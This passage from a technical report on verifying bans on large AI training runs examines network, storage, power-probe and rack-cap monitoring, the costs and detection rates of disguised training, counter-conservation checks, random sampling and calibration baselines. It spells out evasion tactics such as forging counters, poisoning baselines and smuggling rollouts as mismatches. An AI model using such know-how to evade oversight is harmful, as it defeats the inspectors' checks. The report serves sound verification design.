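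Inside a pod, the leaf switches and NICs would also carry any expert traffic that the operator declared. The gradient exchange between the eight pods averages only 0.9 gigabytes a second per GPU, so matching DeepSeek-style decoding could take up to 20 gigabytes a second of padding per GPU, or 40% of a 400-gigabit port. The padding would need no new hardware, but congestion may lengthen training. If Nvidia's flooding experiment is a guide, the increase could range from almost nothing on Spectrum-X to about 60% on conventional Ethernet.

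### The price of looking like serving on the accelerator

Dummy packets hardly change an accelerator's readings, so the operator has to mix training with real serving. One family of disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's test did this with 2, 5, 10 or 20 batches of serving for each batch of training. Because training takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, N serving batches of the same size leave it 3/(3 + N) of the GPU's work, and the run takes (3 + N)/3 times as long:

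| Serving batches per training batch | Training's share of the work | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 38% | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 23% | 4.3 times |
| 20 | 13% | 7.7 times |

On average, the classifier detected this family 87% of the time, even without training on it. An operator could therefore sacrifice a lot for dilution and still be likely to get caught.

Some disguises also increase power use outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari measured a computer's power draw with a wall meter and compared it with the power its GPU reported. The difference was 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy. The extra electricity costs little, but inspectors with a power meter could detect it.

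Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the lost training speed directly. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded five seconds at a time, at 10 million readings a second. In their scenario, the inspectors own the probe, so an operator who controls the GPU's software can't forge the probe's readings.

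The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work, using 17 language models (4 to 21 billion parameters) and 25 other workloads. Their classifier told training, serving and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. It relied heavily on the optimizer update, the part of each training step in which the GPU changes the model's parameters. Memory speed probably limits this part, so the GPU briefly draws less power. Cutting the number of readings 256-fold barely affected the results, which suggests inspectors could use much cheaper recording equipment.

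Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. Compared with ordinary training of the whole model, the disguised runs processed 28.1% to 69.3% fewer training tokens a second. A run would therefore last

1/(1 − 0.281) ≈ 1.4 to 1/(1 − 0.693) ≈ 3.3

times as long. If the same losses applied to the eight pods, a 30-day run would take 42 to 98 days. At $100,000 a day per pod, the extra 12 to 68 days would cost about $9 million to $54 million in lost revenue, less whatever the operator earned if any of the added serving was for real customers.

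Most of these disguises still failed. The researchers tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it detected at least 99% of the disguised training in three of the four cases. It detected LoRA mixed with a lot of serving only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule that looks for the power dip during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. LoRA is also a poor substitute for pretraining because it changes only a small part of a model.

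The range of 1.4 to 3.3 covers only four attempts at a disguise. A better method might have less overhead, while one that reliably fooled the classifier might have more. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, so they couldn't measure the effect of thousands of GPUs waiting for one another. If one GPU pauses to serve a request, its whole group may have to wait, and the loss could be greater than on a single chip.

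### Lucid Computing's traffic cap

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from August 2026, gives the most ambitious published estimate of how much more computing an operator would need under a traffic ceiling. Its design treats each rack of 72 GPUs as a pod and limits the rack's outside link to 1 gigabit a second in each direction. Racks can't contact one another directly, and routers send each incoming request to a random rack. The company claims that training a model of 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the size it estimates for today's frontier models, would require at least 350 times as many GPU-hours under these limits as on an unrestricted cluster.

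Nobody has built or attacked the system yet, and Lucid Computing produced the appendix behind the estimate with an AI research tool. The formula is simple enough to check, however. At 8 bytes per parameter, training the model takes 480 terabytes of memory, and a rack has about 30. The operator has to spread each copy over at least 16 racks, with a different group of layers in each, and every token's data has to pass through all 16 and back. The slowdown is then

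k = v × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × B).

Here v is the number of tokens a second that a rack could train on without the cap (12,000), and S is the number of stages (16). Each token sends b bytes from one stage to the next, about 8,000 after an assumed fourfold compression. A random router picks a rack that holds the right stage with probability f (1/16), and B is the cap of 125 million bytes a second. So

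12,000 × 30 × 8,000 × 16 ÷ 125,000,000 ≈ 370.

Random routing accounts for a factor of 16 in the slowdown, but only if the operator doesn't decide which racks share a router. An operator who did could make every rack behind a router equally useful to the run, and Lucid Computing calculates that the slowdown could then fall to about 25-fold. The company's reference run takes 69 million GPU-hours without restrictions. On 10,000 racks, it would take about four years with a 370-fold slowdown but only about 100 days with a 25-fold one.

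Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, an operator would need 30 to 70 hours to move a rack's part of the model through the capped link. With weekly reshuffles, these transfers would take up 18% to 40% of the link's time.

The slowdown is also inversely proportional to the cap, so raising the cap from 1 to 10 gigabits a second would reduce the slowdown from 370 to 37. Inspectors could set a lower cap for racks that serve only text. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack generates about 100,000 tokens a second. Even at 250 bytes per token, that is 25 megabytes a second, a fifth of the 1-gigabit cap. Lowering the cap to that level would raise the slowdown to about 1,850, but it would leave no room for customers who send many images.

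The size of the covert model matters most. The model in the eight-pod example has 671 billion parameters and needs about 10.7 terabytes for training at a more typical 16 bytes per parameter. That fits in the 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory in one rack, so the operator doesn't need to split the model into stages across racks and has to send only gradients between them. If eight racks each held a copy and took 10 seconds per step, the cap would slow ordinary training by a factor of about 1,900. But Lucid Computing itself cites INTELLECT-1, a run of about 10 billion parameters whose developers reported cutting gradient traffic roughly 400-fold. The same reduction here would bring the slowdown to a factor of about 4.7, so the 30-day run would take under five months. Random routing would probably add little because every rack would hold the same model.

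Lucid Computing excludes models that fit in one rack from its claim, but says the cap and router would still prevent such runs from spreading efficiently over many racks. The example gives some reason to doubt that. The cap looks strong against a model ten times the size of today's largest, but much weaker against one that an operator could already serve from a single rack.

The design would also restrict honest operators. They would have to run web searches and other tools outside the racks, and their racks couldn't fetch cached prompts from one another. Lucid Computing expects most companies to need only modest software changes, but it hasn't fully analyzed the effects.

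### Costs that overlap

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the burdens of evasion add up as inspectors monitor more layers. The effort of keeping the records consistent probably does add up, but lost training time can overlap. Suppose a ceiling of 96 megabytes a second slows the eight pods 4.9-fold. Their GPUs then train for about a fifth of the time and wait for the network the rest of the time. If the operator also has to serve at c = 0.75, which alone would make the run four times as long, it can do the serving while the GPUs wait. The run still takes about 4.9 times as long, rather than 4.9 × 4 ≈ 20 times.

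Fitting both jobs in GPU memory wouldn't be much of an obstacle here, because a pod of 256 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each has about 20 terabytes and the training needs about 10.7. Inspectors should therefore use the largest single slowdown as their estimate and multiply slowdowns only when they know the operator can't combine the work.

The table gives the cost of convincing cover traffic for the eight pods at each point. These costs apply only if inspectors get accurate readings, since an operator who can alter the readings doesn't need cover traffic.

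| Vantage point and evidence | Price to the operator | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Border, flow records only | About 6 Gb/s of dummy traffic and no lost training | Reruns of committed contents would raise it |
| Border, committed contents with reruns | A run at least 1/(1 − c) times as long, or 10 times at c = 0.9 | Low declared use or understated capacity would lower it |
| Storage | Almost nothing if inspectors check only volume; the risk of losing the run if they match files | More frequent site-wide faults would raise it |
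| Spine, independent copies declared, 96 MB/s ceiling | 2,400 times as long with an exchange at every step, 4.9 times with one every 500 steps | A ceiling near 1 MB/s would raise it; better compression would lower it |
| Spine, cache transfers between pods declared | 7.6 times as long with an exchange at every step, little or nothing with one every eight steps | Reruns of the declared prompts would raise it |
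| Leaf switches and NICs, expert decoding declared | Up to 20 GB/s of padding per GPU and steps 0% to about 60% longer | Checks on flow sizes and direction would raise it; a less congested network would lower it |
| Accelerators, power readings | 1.4 to 3.3 times as long in a test on one GPU, where most disguises still failed | Coordination among many GPUs could raise it; new disguises could lower it |
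| Rack links, 1 Gb/s cap with random routing | About 5 times as long for this model; a claimed 350 times or more for one of 60 trillion parameters | A tighter cap would raise it; operator control of the routing would lower the claimed figure to about 25 |

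## Choosing a set of vantage points and checking them against each other

Inspectors can enforce a ban on large training runs without explaining everything a data center does, as long as they can show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run or that the chips behind them couldn't have worked together. On a very large site, the first is hard to show. A site with 200,000 GPUs produces 288 million GPU-hours in two months, 100 times as many as the 2,000-chip run considered earlier would need. Inspectors would have to explain over 99% of the site's work before the remainder was too small for that run. It is usually easier to show that the unexplained chips had no way to exchange enough data.

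Inspectors can choose their vantage points in five steps:

1. Write the forbidden job down as a number of chips and a length of time.
2. Find the largest block of machines that the available readings can't see into, such as a server, a rack or a pod, and work out whether the job would fit inside it.
3. If it wouldn't fit, measure every link that leaves such a block. If it would, get readings from inside.
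4. On each kind of link, take at least some readings with equipment that the operator doesn't control.
5. Convert whatever is still unexplained into chip-hours, and add points until the remainder is too small or too poorly connected for the job.

### Three levels of access

Inspectors with access only to the border can test whether a site served a certain number of tokens from a declared model and whether it exchanged gradients with another site at every step. They should first cover every outside link, including backup lines and any separate management network line, because a single uncovered line could carry whatever the operator wants to hide. They should then add hashes and reruns, because flow records alone are easy to forge. Cankaya argues that perfect capture at the border would in principle make all other taps unnecessary, because every instruction and every result has to cross it.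 In practice, some data would leak through, and any spare capacity would remain unexplained.

If inspectors can also read the switches or the storage network, they can test the claim that no training run spans more than one pod. Cankaya would tap storage before the compute network, but for a ban on large training runs, the better order probably depends on the hardware. Where pods are small, a large run has to send gradients between them, so inspectors can start with the switches' existing port counters and add taps on a few links. In a TPU superpod, thousands of chips can train without using an outside link, so storage is the better second choice. In both cases, inspectors could still miss jobs that fit inside one pod and runs that exchange gradients so rarely that the traffic blends in with cache transfers.

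Inside the server, inspectors can test claims about a single GPU, such as that it ran only the declared model or that it sat idle. They should start with a current probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, because the operator's software can't rewrite its readings. Next, they should use NIC counts from a card that they control. The accelerator's own counters are very easy to collect, so they are a worthwhile supplement. Inspectors need this level of access wherever one rack could run the forbidden job. No one yet knows how well these methods would work on thousands of GPUs.

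### Comparing the counters along a path

Data that crosses a link should show up in the counters at both ends. The bytes the NICs send into a leaf switch should match what the leaf's server-facing ports receive, and the bytes the leaf sends upward should match what the spines receive from it. These comparisons are called conservation checks.

Take one leaf in a pod of 256 GPUs, with 32 NICs below it. In one minute, the declared serving sends 12 terabytes into the leaf, and 1 terabyte of that continues to the spines. The pod is also secretly taking part in the eight-pod training run described earlier, which sends 235 gigabytes a second out of each pod. The pod has eight leaves, so this one carries an eighth of the hidden traffic, or about 1.76 terabytes a minute. The table gives the upward traffic in terabytes:

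| Counter | Actual | Operator forges the NIC counts | Operator forges the NIC and leaf counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by the NICs | 13.76 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Received by the leaf from servers | 13.76 | 13.76 | 12.00 |
| Sent by the leaf to the spines | 2.76 | 2.76 | 1.00 |
| Received by the spines from the leaf | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Mismatch | None | 1.76, between the NICs and the leaf | 1.76, between the leaf and the spines |

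Counters won't match exactly even when nobody has tampered with them. If the two ends of a link take their readings 10 milliseconds apart, 32 full links could carry 16 gigabytes in that gap. The gap can occur at both the start and the end of the minute, for a total of 32 gigabytes. One end might also count a four-byte checksum on every 4,096-byte packet while the other doesn't, which adds about 12 gigabytes. Inspectors should allow for a difference of about 44 gigabytes, and the mismatch in the table is 40 times that. Lost packets can't explain the mismatch, because they would make the receiving count lower than the sending count, and here it is higher.

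A run that exchanges gradients only once every 500 steps is harder to catch this way. If the operator spread the exchange evenly over time, this leaf would carry about 3.5 gigabytes of hidden traffic a minute, well within the allowance. But over a day that adds up to about 5 terabytes, while the clock error is still at most 32 gigabytes. Inspectors could use the packet counts to correct for the checksums and then compare daily totals.

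To hide traffic between two leaves, the operator has to change eight counts, one at each end of four links: the sending NIC to its leaf, that leaf to a spine, the spine to the second leaf, and the second leaf to the receiving NIC. Traffic that crosses another tier of switches would require changing more counts. But an operator who controls all the counters can subtract the same flow from each of them and pass every comparison, so inspectors also need taps on a few links that the operator can't predict.

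Mismatches can also have innocent causes. In-band telemetry makes packets longer at each switch, mirroring creates extra copies, and some switches add gradients together in transit, so they send fewer bytes than they receive. The mismatched totals from SAKURAONE came from an ordinary cluster whose operators had no reason to cheat. Inspectors should first measure the normal difference on each link over a few weeks and then look for changes.

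### Sampling links at random

Inspectors can't examine everything that a pod sends. The processors in Cankaya's design connect to one link at a time, chosen at random, and handle about 0.01% of the pod's outside capacity. If a forbidden job accounts for 1% of the transfers that inspectors sample, the probability that 300 independent samples include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

At one sample an hour, this would take 12 and a half days, which is fast enough to catch a run that lasts months.

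The samples have to be independent. If inspectors record ten transfers in a row on each of 30 links, and all the transfers on a link belong to the same job, they effectively have 30 samples instead of 300, and the probability falls to 26%. A fixed schedule is also risky, because inspectors who sample every 10 seconds could keep missing the gradient exchange in a run with 10-second steps if the exchange takes only a fraction of each step. An operator who could tell which link the inspectors had connected to could also pause the hidden job there.

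The 1% also has to be the job's share of what the inspectors sample. If they connect to links at random moments, they are more likely to catch long transfers than short ones, so a job with 1% of the transfers may make up more or less than 1% of the samples.

Inspectors must also recognize a forbidden transfer once they have sampled it. If they do so only half the time, 300 samples give them a 78% chance of finding one, and they need about 600 to get back to 95%. Cankaya would have the operator label each transfer with its job, its type (such as gradient or cache), its layer and its position in the work. Inspectors could then rerun that part of the declared job and compare the result with the sample. A gradient or a slice of cache contains so many numbers that it is effectively unique, so a false label should fail the comparison. But even a tiny rounding difference in the rerun changes the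 hash completely, so Cankaya suggests the taps might have to store the sampled data itself.

### Recording a baseline from permitted work

Inspectors can judge readings more easily if they know what permitted work looks like on the operator's own machines. Scher and Thiergart propose calibration runs, in which inspectors get temporary access to the code and confirm that the chips are running a permitted job, such as serving a certain model on 128 GPUs, while recording the chips' power, traffic or other activity. Later, without access to the code, they check only whether new readings stay close to the recording.

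Inspectors could instead train a classifier on their own machines, but the operator may use different chips and software. The operator might also fool such a classifier by accepting slower training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a GPU that is 40% busy in training and 20% busy in serving. Slowing the training to match would double its length, which a state might accept. With a calibration run, the hidden work has to look like one specific job, which is much harder. However, inspectors who rely on calibration need access to the code again whenever the operator introduces a new type of work.

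Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea with a current probe on one Nvidia H200. He fitted a detector only to recordings of declared work (generating tokens, reading prompts and sitting idle). It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that he mixed into serving, with a median delay of 3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector.

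The weak point is the baseline. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, so inspectors would notice that mistake immediately. But they wouldn't notice if the operator ran some training during calibration. Kimpson had set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a second recording of declared work exceeded it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in that recording raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed all the training in one run where training and serving shared the GPU. The monitor raised no extra alarms on honest work and still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so inspectors would also have to test it on disguised training to find the problem.

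An operator could inflate a baseline for network traffic in a similar way. Suppose a pod legitimately receives 31 gigabytes a second of cached prompts from other pods. If the operator sends every cache twice during calibration, the baseline will be 62 gigabytes a second. The operator could later send each cache once and use the other 31 gigabytes a second for gradients, which is enough to exchange them about every eight steps in the eight-pod example.

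Inspectors can respond by using the number of prompt tokens to calculate the expected traffic. The result would be only 31 gigabytes a second, so the operator would have to explain the rest. Inspectors should also choose the prompts for the calibration run, compare the results with those from other sites that serve the same model, and repeat the run on dates the operator doesn't know in advance.

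### Model loading, experiments and split serving

Loading a model can set off any alarm based on traffic volume, but inspectors can check the load at several points. Eight pods that each load a 1.34-terabyte model should draw about 10.7 terabytes from storage, or less if they pass copies to one another. The traffic should flow almost entirely toward the GPUs and stop when the copies are complete. Inspectors who have hashes from the storage network can also confirm that the file is the declared model.

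Experiments are harder because they really are training. Konishi and colleagues report that the designers of SAKURAONE planned for jobs that train a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 servers. Each job would use 256 GPUs, as many as a whole pod has in the worked examples, and save several terabytes every hour. Two or three might run at once. An agreement that allows such work should require operators to declare it as training and give them a fixed budget of GPU-hours. Inspectors would check that the experiments don't exchange data with one another, because eight small runs that periodically combine their results amount to one large run.

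Even fully separate experiments could help an operator get ahead. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer points out that a developer could train thousands of small models, each on a rack of about 100 GPUs, and send only the results across the network. Bandwidth limits wouldn't prevent this, so an agreement that aims to slow research as well as large training runs has to limit GPU-hours.

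When serving is split across pods, it may be simplest to ask the operator to keep each group of prefill and decoding servers inside one pod, where DeepSeek's units would fit. If that isn't practical, inspectors can compare traffic at the border with traffic at the spine. For DeepSeek-V3, every million prompt tokens that arrive at the border should cause about 70 gigabytes of cache transfers. The operator may have good reasons to move some caches more than once, but would have to declare them.

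### Reinforcement learning on monitored machines

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, in which the model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task. Clymer therefore imagines a developer with 95% of its computing power in monitored data centers and 5% in secret ones. The monitored machines generate the rollouts, and the secret ones calculate the updates. No gradients would cross the monitored network, and power readings would look like those from serving because the GPUs would be running a model.

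One objection is that the developer has to keep sending new checkpoints back to the monitored machines. If each rack can receive only 100 kilobytes a second, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 78 days to arrive, even at one byte per parameter. Clymer suggests splitting the model into independent experts of about 3 gigabytes and putting each on a different server, so that uploading one would take about eight hours. Developers normally update the model every few minutes, but Clymer thinks a delay of a few hours probably wouldn't matter much. To support the splitting, he cites a paper in which researchers divided a model into 32 independent experts, but it is far from clear that this would work for a frontier model during reinforcement learning.

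The developer also has to get the rollouts out. Inspectors who rerun the declared model couldn't reproduce them, because they come from a different model. Clymer says that current prototypes have to tolerate mismatches in about 1% of the output, so the developer could send out the best 1% of rollouts as apparent errors. He doesn't expect this to slow training much, but he also cites results in which training had already begun to get worse when researchers kept only a sixteenth of the rollouts. Discarding 99% could therefore hurt training considerably.

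In Clymer's view, any one of three measures would probably make the scheme impractical with current methods:

- Inspectors show that the declared serving uses more than 95% of the machines' computing power or memory.
- They have the machines' memory erased every few minutes, before a new checkpoint can finish arriving.
- They make reruns so exact that less than 0.01% of the output could carry anything else.

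Erasing memory is probably the hardest to verify. To rule out a hidden 1-gigabyte model in a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.005% of the memory. Clymer originally left open whether any of the three could be ready on short notice, but later added that he thinks they could, and that memory checks and reruns are the most likely to work.

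Inspectors who are worried about reinforcement learning, or about training that relies heavily on synthetic data, should therefore prioritize reruns at the border over more readings from the switches or GPUs. Scher and Thiergart warn that if training comes to consist mostly of generating data with existing models, bandwidth limits may hardly slow it.

### Confidentiality and false alarms

Each added vantage point gives inspectors more information about the operator's business. Flow records at the border show roughly how much demand the operator has. At the switches, inspectors could divide the size of a cache transfer by the number of tokens to learn something about the model's design. About 70 kilobytes per token would suggest DeepSeek-V3, for example, while 516 kilobytes would suggest LLaMA-3.1 405B. Inspectors could also use the size of a declared experiment's gradients to work out how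 many parameters its model has.

Calibration runs are the most intrusive because they require access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors look at the code only while the model works on harmless data, since the readings should be much the same whether the prompts are about sports or cybersecurity. If taps have to store samples of gradients or caches, both sides should guard the storage, and the samples should go only to the checking facility.

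Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power. They recommend monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

False alarms further reduce confidentiality, because an operator may have to reveal more each time to clear itself. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a pod of 256 GPUs would produce about 700 alarms a day, though the true rate could be much higher or lower because the estimate is based on a single alarm. Measuring power for the whole site doesn't solve the problem. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that looks for the regular rise and fall of power during training steps, and they note that other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

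Inspectors can reduce false alarms by waiting for two kinds of readings to agree. Suppose switch readings and power readings each wrongly flag an honest pod on 1% of days and catch a forbidden job on 90% of days. On a site with 781 pods, either method alone would cause about eight false alarms a day. If their errors are independent, both methods would wrongly flag the same pod on the same day about once every 13 days. Both would still catch a forbidden job on 81% of days, which is enough for a run that lasts months. The errors won't be entirely independent, though, because a new version of the serving software could change traffic and power on the same day.

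If one source raises an alarm, inspectors should therefore ask the operator a question it can answer without revealing much, such as whether it has changed its software. If a second source also raises an alarm, inspectors could ask to rerun some of the recorded work, and would request access to the code only if the rerun failed. Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access an alarm should give inspectors, and the parties would need to settle that before the first alarm.
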